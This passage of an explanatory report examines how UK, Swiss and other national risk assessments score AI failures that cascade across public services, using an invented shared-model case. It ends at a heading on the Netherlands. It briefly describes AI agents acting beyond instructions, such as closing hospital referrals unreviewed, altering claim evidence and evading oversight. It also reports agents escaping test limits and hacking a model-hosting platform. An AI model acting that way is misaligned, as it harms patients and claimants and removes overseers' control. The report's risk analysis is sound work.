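# How national risk assessments model AI failures that cascade across government sectors

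## What national risk assessments do and what counts as a cascading AI failure

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic review of the emergencies that could do serious harm at national level, such as pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and long power cuts. Officials use it to decide what to plan for. Many governments also publish a list of the assessed risks, called a risk register, often in reduced form because the full assessment is classified. Artificial intelligence is hard to fit into these documents because the assessments mostly take emergencies one at a time and make one department responsible for each, whereas a government can run hospital referrals, benefit claims and emergency calls on the same AI model.

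The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compared twenty member countries in *National Risk Assessments* and described how governments use the assessments to support decisions about managing risk. Its 2014 recommendation on the subject asks governments to think of a critical risk as the combination of an event's likelihood and its potential for consequences of national significance.

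The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, a later survey of 34 countries, covers 2017 to 2023. Publishing a risk register was the exception in 2016 but has since become common. COVID-19 showed, however, that governments were weak at using their risk analyses to decide which preparations to fund, so a thorough assessment does not guarantee readiness. The OECD also lists AI among the technological risks that governments need to understand better, but a survey ending in 2023 can cover few of the AI systems that governments run today.

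### Who writes the assessment and who reads it

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because its government publishes both a risk register and a guide to the method behind it. The work starts with the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) explains that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, sets out the most serious acute risks in this assessment and in the public National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office, the classified version is used by central government and by local resilience forums, which are regional partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. The public version, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is for businesses, charities and other people who plan for emergencies.

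The public register does not match the classified assessment entry for entry. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) acknowledges that some highly sensitive areas are left unpublished or are not listed individually. The classified assessment may therefore include a kind of AI failure that has no entry in the public register.

Each risk has a risk owner, the department responsible for assessing and planning for it. Owners estimate the likelihood and impact of their risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the estimates. Canada gathers evidence more widely from the start. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes assessment sessions with provinces, municipalities, Indigenous organisations, academics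 and companies as well as federal departments.

Each department owns the risks in its sector. A sector here means an area of public service or regulated infrastructure with its own responsible department, such as health, energy or benefits. This arrangement sensibly puts the people who know hospitals in charge of planning for them. However, the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* warns that decentralised assessment can leave no single body responsible for a risk that several departments would have to handle together. Under the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on who should lead when that is unclear, and coordinates the response in the meantime. This settles who takes charge once an emergency has begun, but does less to settle who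 should have anticipated it.

### How officials sort and score risks

An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a flood. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that erodes security, the economy or way of life, and can make acute risks worse. The UK government gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as examples of chronic risks. It assesses chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them.

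The line between acute and chronic risks is partly a matter of convenience. Under earlier internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials had to cover both types in one assessment and describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the 2023 public register to make it easier for emergency planners to use. At every update, risk owners must still give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse.

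Officials score each risk on its reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version once they have set aside highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the UK government assumes an event that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, although milder floods are more likely. The score therefore depends heavily on how the risk's owner writes the scenario. An AI outage confined to one hospital trust would score very differently from an outage across every public service that uses the same model.

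The scores go onto a likelihood-impact matrix, which plots each risk by its chance of occurring in a set period and the harm it would do. A national power outage, for instance, is rated low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact. The matrix lets a minister quickly compare risks as different as a heatwave and a terrorist attack.

Governments also build response capabilities that depend less on any one scenario. A response capability is something a government can do in an emergency, along with the people, powers and equipment needed to do it. The UK government maintains stockpiles and expert response teams because it reasons that many risks with different causes have the same consequences.

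### One model, three services

Suppose a government buys a single AI model for use in three sectors. Hospitals use it to sort referrals by urgency. The benefits department uses it to decide which claims to pay immediately and which to pass to a caseworker. Emergency control rooms use it to rank incoming calls. The model is a shared AI provider, meaning a company or model that services in several sectors rely on.

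The case is invented, but similar dependence exists in practice. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, judge that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

All three services could be in trouble in the same week for different reasons. Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, caution scholars and practitioners against using such terms superficially or ambiguously. The relevant terms for the three services are cascade, common-cause failure and compounding risks.

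In a cascade, the failure of one system causes the failure of others that depend on it. Suppose hospitals, ambulance control rooms and the benefits office use copies of the same model, and only the hospitals' copy fails, ranking urgent referrals as routine. Patients get worse while they wait, and some call an ambulance. Control rooms then get more calls than they can answer. Other patients cannot get the hospital letters they need to support a disability claim, so the benefits queue grows too. The model is still sorting calls and claims correctly. The failure spreads through sick people and missing paperwork over days or weeks, so officials have some chance to interrupt it, for example by accepting claims without the letter.

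Some of these links are interdependencies, in which two systems each need the other to work. Control rooms need hospitals to take patients in, and hospitals need ambulances to bring and transfer them. A problem can therefore return to the service where it started. For example, ambulances stuck outside a full hospital cannot move patients out of it.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness, without one bringing down another. To the public, this can look similar to a cascade. For example, the company behind the model releases a faulty update overnight, and by morning referrals, claims and calls are all in the wrong order. Accepting claims without a hospital letter would not help, because the hospitals did not cause the benefits department's problem. A second supplier would help, as would staff who still know how to sort cases by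 hand. The shared cause can also be hard to recognise, since three departments may each spend the morning treating the fault as their own.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the mechanism in general terms: if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures may become correlated. The paper is a conceptual study of much more extreme outcomes and does not estimate the correlation. Its more useful contribution here is the rule that an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of ways to recover each need their own explanation, and that proving one does not prove the others.

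Compounding risks are separate emergencies that coincide and make each other harder to handle. For example, the model might fail only in hospitals, in the same week as a major flood and an unrelated payment system fault that delays benefits. None of these events caused another, but the flood fills the emergency lines while hospital staff are sorting referrals by hand, families who have lost their homes cannot get money, and officials who could have helped with one problem are busy with the other two.

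The distinction matters when estimating likelihood. For example, each service might have a 1 in 100 chance of serious failure in a given year.

- If the failures are independent, as with compounding risks, the chance that all three happen in the same year is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. The chance of all three in the same week is lower still.
- If all three services fail whenever the shared model fails, and only then, the chance of losing them together is 1 in 100, which is ten thousand times higher.
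- A cascade depends on how often the failure passes on. If one hospital failure in ten goes on to disable both other services, cascades that start in hospitals have a yearly chance of 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000.

The numbers are made up, but a department that looked only at its own service would arrive at about 1 in 100 in all three situations.

Official language can blur these differences. The UK government advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, "like power and water outages", happened at the same time. Such outages might coincide by chance, but officials also describe a national power outage in the same guide as the start of a "domino effect" that takes down water, communications and transport, which is a cascade. An operator who expects a power failure to cut off the water will buy a generator for the pumps, while one preparing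 for a coincidence needs something else, perhaps spare staff. In *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) states that the government encourages policy makers to identify both linked and compound risks at every update.

Actual incidents will often be mixtures. Tuesday's faulty update hits all three services at once, and then the misranked referrals send extra patients to a control room that is already misranking calls. The labels therefore suit the links between failures better than they suit whole incidents. Strictly, a cascading AI failure is one in which an AI system fails and disables the service that uses it, which causes other services that depend on that service to fail, so the faulty update alone does not qualify, however many departments it hits.

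### What "AI failure" covers

The simplest AI failure is an outage. The model stops returning answers, and staff notice within minutes.

A systematic error is harder to spot because the model keeps working and no alarm sounds. The model gets one class of cases wrong in the same way every time, so the harm grows with each day's cases. It might rank every referral from a particular type of clinic as routine, or turn down claims from people whose working hours vary.

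Compromise by an attacker can look like either of these. An attacker who controls the model, or the data and instructions that reach it, can choose its errors, for example by moving calls from one city to the bottom of the queue. Attackers can also use a working AI system as a tool, and the UK government notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The AI in those attacks is doing what its user wants, so they count as AI failures only if they disable or corrupt an AI system that a service relies on.

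Lastly, an AI agent, a system that performs complex tasks with little human supervision, may act outside its instructions. An agent told to shorten the referral backlog might close referrals without telling a doctor, or use its access to hospital records to alter the evidence behind benefit claims. The British government uses the term "loss of control" for cases where such a system evades human oversight altogether. The science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are set up to handle. It is a press release and gives no worked scenario or estimate of likelihood.

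Some of these failures are easier than others to classify as acute or chronic. An outage is acute because it is a discrete event. A systematic error that goes unnoticed for eight months behaves like a chronic risk until someone finds it, then becomes an emergency with thousands of cases to reopen.

We therefore need to know where governments have put AI in their risk registers, and whether any entry resembles the case of a single model supporting several services. We also need to know how AI failures spread from one service to another, since an invented case can show only that such spread is possible. The harder question is whether a grid that gives each risk one likelihood and one impact can show that spread at all.

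## How the United Kingdom scores risks and where it places AI

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, so the national likelihood-impact matrix has no separate entry for it. The matrix can cover an AI failure only under other entries, such as a cyber attack or a digital outage. How officials choose and score those entries determines whether they cover one model failing in several public services.

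### How a risk gets onto the matrix

Departments propose the risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released guidance written for an earlier edition of the classified assessment. The guidance required a department that wanted to add a risk to make a written case with references, which could cite a recent emergency, new research or a change in the country's vulnerability. A cross-government steering group then discussed whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably fall on the matrix.

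Departments also generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. Officials kept candidates that fell short "under review", sometimes because there was too little evidence to assess them and sometimes because a more likely risk would have a similar impact. The second reason could easily exclude an AI failure, because officials could choose not to list the failure of a shared model separately if its effects were much like those of any other IT outage.

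Once a risk is included in the assessment, its owner writes the reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in a set period. The UK government uses five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks, which can change much faster. Owners estimate the chance of an accident from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they consider the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

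The Cabinet Office then converts the estimates into scores. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the many kinds of harm:

| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

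In the invented case of the shared model, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a faulty update will disrupt all three services. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which gives a likelihood score of 3. This is very close to the top of the band, since a yearly chance of 1.1% would come to 5.4% over five years and score 4.

The same three services could fail in other ways, which would change the score. With the made-up figures used earlier, a cascade that starts in hospitals has a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 a year, or 0.5% over five years, and scores 2. Three unrelated failures, at one in a million, fall below the 1 in 100,000 minimum and would probably never enter the assessment. An owner who did not know that the services shared a model might therefore dismiss a risk that should score 3.

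The United Kingdom assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two, which makes their likelihood scores slightly harder to compare. If an accident and an attack involving the same model each have a 5% chance over their assessment periods, the accident has about a 1% chance of happening in any given year and the attack about 2.5%.

Owners also score the harm from 0 to 5 in seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order. If the faulty update leads to 60 deaths and costs £300 million, it scores 3 on both measures. Expert panels then look for missing information, uncertainty and inconsistent scores. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

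Finally, officials plot the scenario as a dot, with lines extending from it to show how uncertain the scores are. Under the earlier guidance, officials used the dot's position to divide risks into red, amber, yellow and green, and to judge whether a risk probably needed its own plan or could be covered by generic planning.

### How seven impact scores become one

The UK government's published descriptions differ on how officials turn seven impact scores into the single score on the matrix. According to the *National Risk Register* (2025), officials combine the seven into an overall score. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. Neither gives a formula.

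Averaging the scores could give a much lower rating than using the highest score. Suppose the faulty update scores 4 for essential services, 3 for human welfare, 3 for the economy, 2 for public behaviour, 1 for security and 0 for the other two dimensions. The average is 1.9, which rounds to 2, or "limited". The highest score is 4, or "significant".

The two descriptions can be reconciled if officials add up the harm that each score represents. The impact scale is logarithmic, so each step represents several times as much harm as the one below. If the multiple is five, as it is for deaths, a score of 1 is worth 1 unit of harm, 2 is worth 5, 3 is worth 25 and 4 is worth 125. The example then totals 181 units, 125 of them from essential services. A score of 5 needs 625 units, so the overall score stays at 4. This method would combine all seven dimensions, and the worst one would still nearly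 always decide the result. It is only a guess, but it fits both descriptions better than a plain average does.

The way indicators are combined within each dimension may also affect the score. Under the guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, essential services had separate indicators for transport, energy, water, food, health and finance, and a Cabinet Office tool turned all the indicators into a score. If the worst indicator largely determines the score, losing hospitals and benefit payments together may score no higher than losing hospitals alone. The loss of benefit payments would then count only if it raised another measure, such as deaths or economic cost.

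A single entry's score can still include knock-on harm if the risk's owner has worked out how the failure would spread. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for losing drinking water to 5, the maximum, after further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than expected. A national power outage, which would also disrupt other utilities, scores 5 too. To assess the failure of a shared AI model in this way, the owner would need to know which services use it and what staff would do without it.

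The earlier guidance also set a limit on what the assessment could score. It covered single events, and officials gave no score to scenarios in which several risks happened at once. Owners listed the related risks alongside the score under two labels:

- Linked risks happen at about the same time because they share a cause or because one causes another. Storms, for instance, make river flooding more likely.
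- Compound risks have separate causes, but one makes the other much worse, as when snow arrives during a fuel shortage.

The compound label corresponds to compounding risks. The linked label is less helpful because it covers both common-cause failures and cascades. Failures in hospitals, benefits and emergency calls would count as linked whether one faulty update hit all three or trouble in hospitals gradually overwhelmed the other two, but the two cases need different plans.

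### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

In its 2023 risk register, the UK government listed AI systems among the chronic risks it had already named but did not assess them. Professional Security regretted the omission in its *uk risk register digest* and found that the register used the word "cascading" only twice about linked failures. In the 2025 register, the government acknowledged that AI has implications for both chronic and acute risks. Its two examples were more misinformation and a less competitive economy if the country handles AI badly.

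The UK government published a fuller treatment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It used a separate method because chronic risks are systemic and long-lasting, which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. Officials first reviewed the literature and had government and academic experts challenge their findings. They then used futures methods, which are structured ways to explore how a situation might develop without predicting a single outcome. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. AI therefore has a written assessment and a diagram, but no likelihood or impact score.

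The AI assessment focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It covers misuse by criminals, disinformation, job losses, energy use and the concentration of market power. It also covers two problems that resemble failures that could occur inside a public service: biased training data, which can lead a system to make unfair decisions, and data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful data to skew a system's outputs. It does not cover an outage of a model that public services rely on, or an AI agent that acts outside its instructions.

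The diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, such as fraud and organised crime, and two are acute, namely cyber attack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. In both acute cases, the danger is that someone will use a working AI system as a weapon or to design one. The government presents the seven connections as examples, so there may be others, but the choice suggests that officials were thinking mainly about misuse.

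Another entry in the analysis, on the dominance of global technology companies, comes closest to the problem of a shared AI provider. In it, the government warns that reliance on a small group of providers creates operational, financial and security weaknesses. Two companies controlled 70–90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, and customers can find it hard to switch. Dominance also gives these companies more money to develop AI models, which concentrates the risks of AI in the same few companies.

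The government counts 19 other risks and vulnerabilities that this dominance affects, and only two chronic risks that affect it. Officials conclude that work on other risks would do little to reduce it, so it needs its own measures. The count doesn't measure how strong each connection is or how often a provider's failure would bring down a service.

Another entry, on reliance on digital platforms, provides part of the missing path. Growing reliance on digital services encourages the use of AI within them, and dependence on digital platforms makes financial systems more vulnerable to technological failure, which is an acute risk. Together, these connections link AI to a breakdown in payments, but the government does not make that link itself or estimate how likely such a sequence is.

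The government recommends that organisations use the analysis to build such paths themselves by choosing several chronic risks, writing short scenarios in which they combine, and tracing the consequences over 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years. In its worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves. The exercise can show how one problem leads to another, which is hard to show with a single dot on a risk matrix. But these timescales are poorly suited to sudden failures, such as a faulty update that disrupts three services overnight.

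The analysis may also age quickly. The government describes it as a snapshot and plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, whereas it can update the acute assessment whenever the evidence changes. The analysis's slower schedule suits AI poorly because AI capabilities are growing fast. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, cites tests by the government's AI Security Institute. These found that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the five-month rate, the length would have grown about fivefold in the year after the analysis came out.

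### The nearest entries in the 2026 register

The July 2026 register has two new entries that come closer to an AI failure. Risk 41 is national disruption to data infrastructure. Risk 42 is "digital resilience failure", which Defence Online (2026) connects to lessons from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Both have an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. They share a square with severe space weather and a spell of very low temperatures and heavy snow.

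The dot for risk 42 does not show the wide uncertainty in its scores. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the government puts the likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, which is one band either side of the dot on both scales. Measured by deaths alone, a moderate impact could mean 41 and a catastrophic one means more than 1,000.

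Risk 42 does show that the register can represent a technical failure that hits many sectors at once. In its scenario, communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems all shut down, and the government gives the whole failure one entry with one pair of scores. An outage of a shared AI model would look fairly similar, since services would stop, staff would notice, and engineers would try to get the system running again.

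A systematic error would leave every system running, and the main work would be to find and reopen the affected cases. Plans for a digital outage would help little with that, and might delay the response if they relied on someone reporting that a system was down.

Under the rules in the register's 2025 edition, officials add another scenario to a risk when it would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. Officials give these scenarios the same number but different letters, as with coastal, river and surface water flooding. A silent AI error could reasonably qualify as a second scenario under risk 42, even if officials did not want to create a separate AI entry.

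In its 2026 guide, the UK government counts 87 standalone risks and "8 linked scenarios", for a total of 95. The linked scenarios appear to be lettered variants of the same risks, such as the flooding entries 53a, 53b and 53c. The matrix has 13 lettered entries that share five numbers, so there are eight more entries than numbers. These scenarios appear to have little to do with the linked risks in the classified assessment, where one event can cause another.

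Similar events can receive different scores because their scenarios differ. The register also includes a cyber attack on data infrastructure, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, one level below that of risk 41. The attack scenario involves one or more data centres, while risk 41 involves disruption on a national scale, so the scores don't show that attacks on data centres are milder than accidents.

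AI can also affect the scores of existing entries, because risk owners must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on hospitals, for instance, would have to account for AI allowing less skilled people to launch one.

This duty is useful, but it starts from the acute risks already on the list. A risk's owner has to consider how AI affects a cyber attack or a pandemic, but nobody has to consider what happens if a hospital's AI goes wrong, unless an existing entry covers that kind of failure. Risk 42 may now cover outages.

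### The unpublished AI risk register

The government scores individual AI risks in a register that it has not published. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify and assess AI risks and maintain the register, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The team includes policymakers and AI experts. The register gives the likelihood and impact of each risk, according to a February 2024 answer on the same site.

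At that point the department planned to publish the register and call for evidence on its contents from spring 2024. According to Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked how many risks the register contained, the department gave no number and repeated its commitment to publish. The government changed that summer, and in December 2024 the new science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament only that it was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

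Ministers have since said in broad terms that the register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, as well as loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also includes the failure of a single provider disrupting several services. They also cannot compare its scores with those for floods or power cuts, or check whether it uses the same scales.

Ownership of AI risks is divided even with a separate register. The Central AI Risk Function finds owners for the risks across government, according to Parallel Parliament. In many cases the science department was not in charge of reducing them, according to a later answer on the same site. This arrangement does not settle who should own the risk that a model used by several sectors will fail.

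The science department no longer exists in its old form. Other departments took over its functions, according to the UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* (July 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. If the AI risk team moved too, it may now be close to the officials who run the National Security Risk Assessment. That could make it easier to transfer an AI scenario from one register to the other, although a reorganisation can also leave people unsure who is responsible for what.

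### Whether AI belongs among the acute risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected in 2023 that AI was missing from the acute risks. The classification matters because an acute risk gets a reasonable worst-case scenario, a position on the matrix and a list of the capabilities needed to respond, while the government tends to handle chronic risks through changes in policy and strategy. A department that has only the chronic assessment of AI knows it should be concerned but has no scenario for testing its emergency plans.

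In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's register included loss of control, but he did not say whether the next edition would include it. When that edition came out in July, the accompanying guide still treated AI as a chronic risk, and none of the new entries it described was a failure of an AI system.

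The government has reasonable grounds for its position. Many effects of AI, such as changes to jobs and trust in information, are gradual and have no obvious point at which they become an emergency. The House of Lords Library describes the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain. It also reports that in October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of autonomous systems evading human control as a potential future risk. A risk owner would have little evidence for choosing between a 0.2% and a 5% chance of loss of control, so a score could look more precise than the evidence allows.

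Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the argument that AI risks are mainly gradual. Narayan told Parliament in September about several incidents in which AI agents, left to work for hours or days, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases. A few days earlier, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked for the government's assessment of an incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

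These were discrete events, which is how the government defines an acute risk. They are not conclusive, because the register covers events that would cause serious harm at national level, and a break-in at one technology company falls far short of that. But a department could use such evidence to propose a new risk under the earlier guidance, which allowed for lessons from incidents in the UK and abroad.

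Uncertainty about the numbers is also a weaker objection than it seems, because the government could show that uncertainty for AI. It did so for digital resilience failure, which it listed with a likelihood somewhere between 1% and over 25%.

The parliamentary exchanges in early 2026 focused on loss of control, which is probably the hardest AI failure to estimate. It may also be better to start with a much more ordinary failure, such as a faulty update to a model that several services share. A risk owner could estimate the likelihood of such an update from past software outages, and its impact from a list of the services that use the model and how long each could manage without it. Departments would first have to compile that list together, because no single department could do it from its own records.

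## How other countries and the European Union assess AI

Switzerland keeps AI off its risk matrix, the Netherlands has no separate theme for it, and Ireland names it as a strategic risk. The three countries also record the links between emergencies differently. When several services share an AI model, those links probably matter more than where AI appears in a list.

Switzerland's national risk assessment is more recent than the Dutch and Irish ones. The *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), covers 44 hazards, none of which is an AI failure. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network with five research bodies and two intelligence services at its core, produced the Dutch equivalent, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). Ireland runs two assessments, and AI appears in the one on strategic risks, the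 Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024).

| | Switzerland | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI appears | As a trend that affects other risks | Not among the nine themes, though an attack on a cloud provider ranks high | As a strategic risk, together with other advanced technologies |
| Scale | Frequency against damage in francs, with a separate plausibility scale for attacks | Five points each for likelihood and impact | Strategic risks listed under five headings |
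| Timing | New edition every five years | 2022 edition still underpins strategy to 2029 | Strategic risks yearly, emergencies every three years |
| Who is responsible | BABS runs the analysis, and each federal body plans for its own risks | The network scores risks, and the government sets priorities | A lead department for each risk |
| Links between risks | A map of hazards that trigger or worsen one another | A written discussion of how risks depend on each other | No standard procedure for emerging risks that cut across departments |

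### How Switzerland adds up the harm

Swiss officials outline three scenarios for each hazard (considerable, large and extreme) and score only the large one. In the electricity shortage example in BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), supply falls short by 15% with 5 weeks of restrictions in the considerable scenario, 30% with 12 weeks in the large one, and 40% with 16 weeks in the extreme one.

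The UK scores the worst plausible version of a risk, whereas the Swiss score a scenario while accepting that much worse events could happen. The Swiss also limit how freely officials can write the scenario by requiring a large event to meet several set criteria, such as affecting many regions or needing more help than a single canton can provide. An AI model's failure in one hospital would probably not qualify as a large event, but its failure in hospitals across the country might.

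Groups of 7 to 20 experts then estimate how often the event would happen and how much damage it would do. They follow the Delphi method, in which they make individual estimates, discuss them and agree on a value. About 265 people took part in the latest edition, but only 6% of them, around 16 people, came from academia. With 44 hazards to assess, that could be too few for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

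The experts consider twelve kinds of damage, from deaths to lost trust in the state, and BABS converts them all into francs. It counts each death as 7.4 million francs. It then works out the expected damage per year by multiplying the total by the yearly chance of the event:

- A pandemic has an expected damage of about 8.8 billion francs a year. It happens about once in 30 years, so a single pandemic would cost roughly 264 billion.
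- A major power cut is equally frequent but has an expected damage of 260 million francs a year, or about 7.8 billion per event.
- A severe earthquake happens about once in 1,200 years and has an expected damage of 130 million francs a year, or about 156 billion per event.

The earthquake would therefore do 20 times as much damage as the power cut, but the power cut is the larger risk.

Adding up harms in francs also avoids a weakness of the UK method, in which the worst type of harm may largely determine the score. Suppose the faulty update from the invented case caused 60 deaths and 300 million francs of economic damage in Switzerland. The deaths would count as 444 million francs, making 744 million in total. If the failure of benefit payments added another 200 million, the Swiss total would rise to 944 million, but the UK score might not change.

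The change would still be hard to see on the Swiss matrix because the damage scale is logarithmic. The dot would move only a tenth of the distance between 100 million and 1 billion francs. The expected damage would be about 9.4 million francs a year, far below the 260 million for a power cut. On these made-up numbers, Swiss officials would have good reason to worry about power cuts first.

One of the twelve kinds of damage is the interruption of essential supplies and services. BABS lists 20 such supplies and services and records which ones each hazard would disrupt. The list includes emergency calls and hospital care but not benefit payments. Experts can add a service that matters for a particular hazard, so the benefits failure would appear only if an expert thought to add it.

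Attacks go on a separate matrix because officials have too little experience to estimate how often they happen. Experts instead rate how plausible an attack is, based on the attackers' intent and ability and on the attack's feasibility. A faulty update and a deliberate attack on the same model would therefore go on different matrices, even if they disabled the same services. An AI agent that acted outside its instructions would be harder to place, because it might choose its actions as an attacker does, but the method has no obvious way to rate intent when no person intended the harm.

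### Why Switzerland dropped its data centre scenario

The UK added national disruption to data infrastructure to its register in July 2026. Five months earlier, Switzerland had removed data centre failure from its analysis. In the Swiss scenario, one centre failed completely and lost all its data. BABS and the responsible specialists concluded that the scenario was still possible but out of date, partly because of cloud services, and that it was less important for civil protection than other hazards.

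The reasoning is sound for a fire or a flood, because a cloud company can keep copies of the data elsewhere and move the work to another site. But a faulty update can reach every site at once, and the company may serve far more customers than any single data centre did. Cloud services may therefore have made the old scenario less likely but a common-cause failure more serious.

BABS took account of this kind of fault in another scenario, the failure of a mobile phone network. The old version assumed that damage to a central piece of hardware caused the failure. The new version starts with a software error that shuts down a large provider's whole network for three days at the start of a working week. Emergency calls still get through because phones can switch to a competitor's network.

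This is probably the best existing template for the failure of a shared AI model. It has one provider, one technical fault and many users, and it includes the backup that keeps the most urgent service running. Assessors adapting it for AI would have to establish whether emergency control rooms could switch to another model as easily as a phone switches networks. Switching models might be harder, since staff would need to test the new model on their own calls before trusting its rankings.

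BABS could add such a scenario without changing its rules. It selects hazards that have caused emergencies in Switzerland, that have caused great damage abroad and could also occur in Switzerland, or that could cause an emergency. The last criterion is broad enough to include an event that has never happened. BABS chooses from its *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023), which contains more than 100 hazards.

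So far, the analysis has included AI as a trend. The Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich studies developments that could affect civil protection, and BABS uses the results when it selects hazards. CSS's *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024) lists big data and AI as one of twelve trends. In its 2026 report, BABS warns that automated monitoring and control can make infrastructure more resilient but can also increase the risk of system-wide failure, which is close to the problem of a shared model. But when BABS and its partners rated how strongly five trends would affect particular hazards, they included digitalisation and autonomous robots but did not rate AI separately.

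### A map of links between hazards

The latest Swiss edition is the first to examine systematically how hazards affect one another. BABS asked the agency responsible for each hazard what could trigger or worsen it, and what it could trigger or worsen in turn, then compared the answers. Asking both questions helps because one agency may notice a link that another has missed. For instance, the agency responsible for mobile networks might name power cuts as a cause of network failures even if the electricity experts had not thought about phones.

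BABS drew the results as a network. Thicker lines show stronger links, and larger circles show hazards that can set off or worsen more of the others. Armed conflict, earthquakes, floods and storms have many links. For example, a storm can cause a power cut that brings down the mobile network. Some effects take much longer. Months after a forest fire at Ronco sopra Ascona, heavy rain caused a huge debris flow because the trees no longer protected the slope.

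The map would be less helpful for tracing the failure of a shared AI model, for two reasons.

AI failure is not one of the 44 hazards on the map, so a reader cannot trace the effects of a faulty AI model as they can those of a power cut. The mapped hazards are mostly emergencies such as floods and accidents, while disruptions to hospitals and emergency calls appear in a separate record. Officials would have to combine the map and this record to trace how trouble in hospitals overwhelms ambulance control rooms.

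BABS also left coincidences off the map because the possible combinations are too numerous and their effects too uncertain. Its category for these "cumulative" relations includes both unrelated emergencies that happen together and several emergencies with the same trigger. In the terms used here, it mixes compounding risks with common-cause failures. The UK's "linked" label has a similar flaw.

The map gives no probabilities for the paths it shows, so officials cannot use it to estimate how often a power cut would lead to a second emergency. BABS acknowledges that the analysis needs much more work and suggests that future editions could use combined scenarios. The failure of a shared AI model would be a good candidate for one.

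### How the Netherlands ranks a cloud attack

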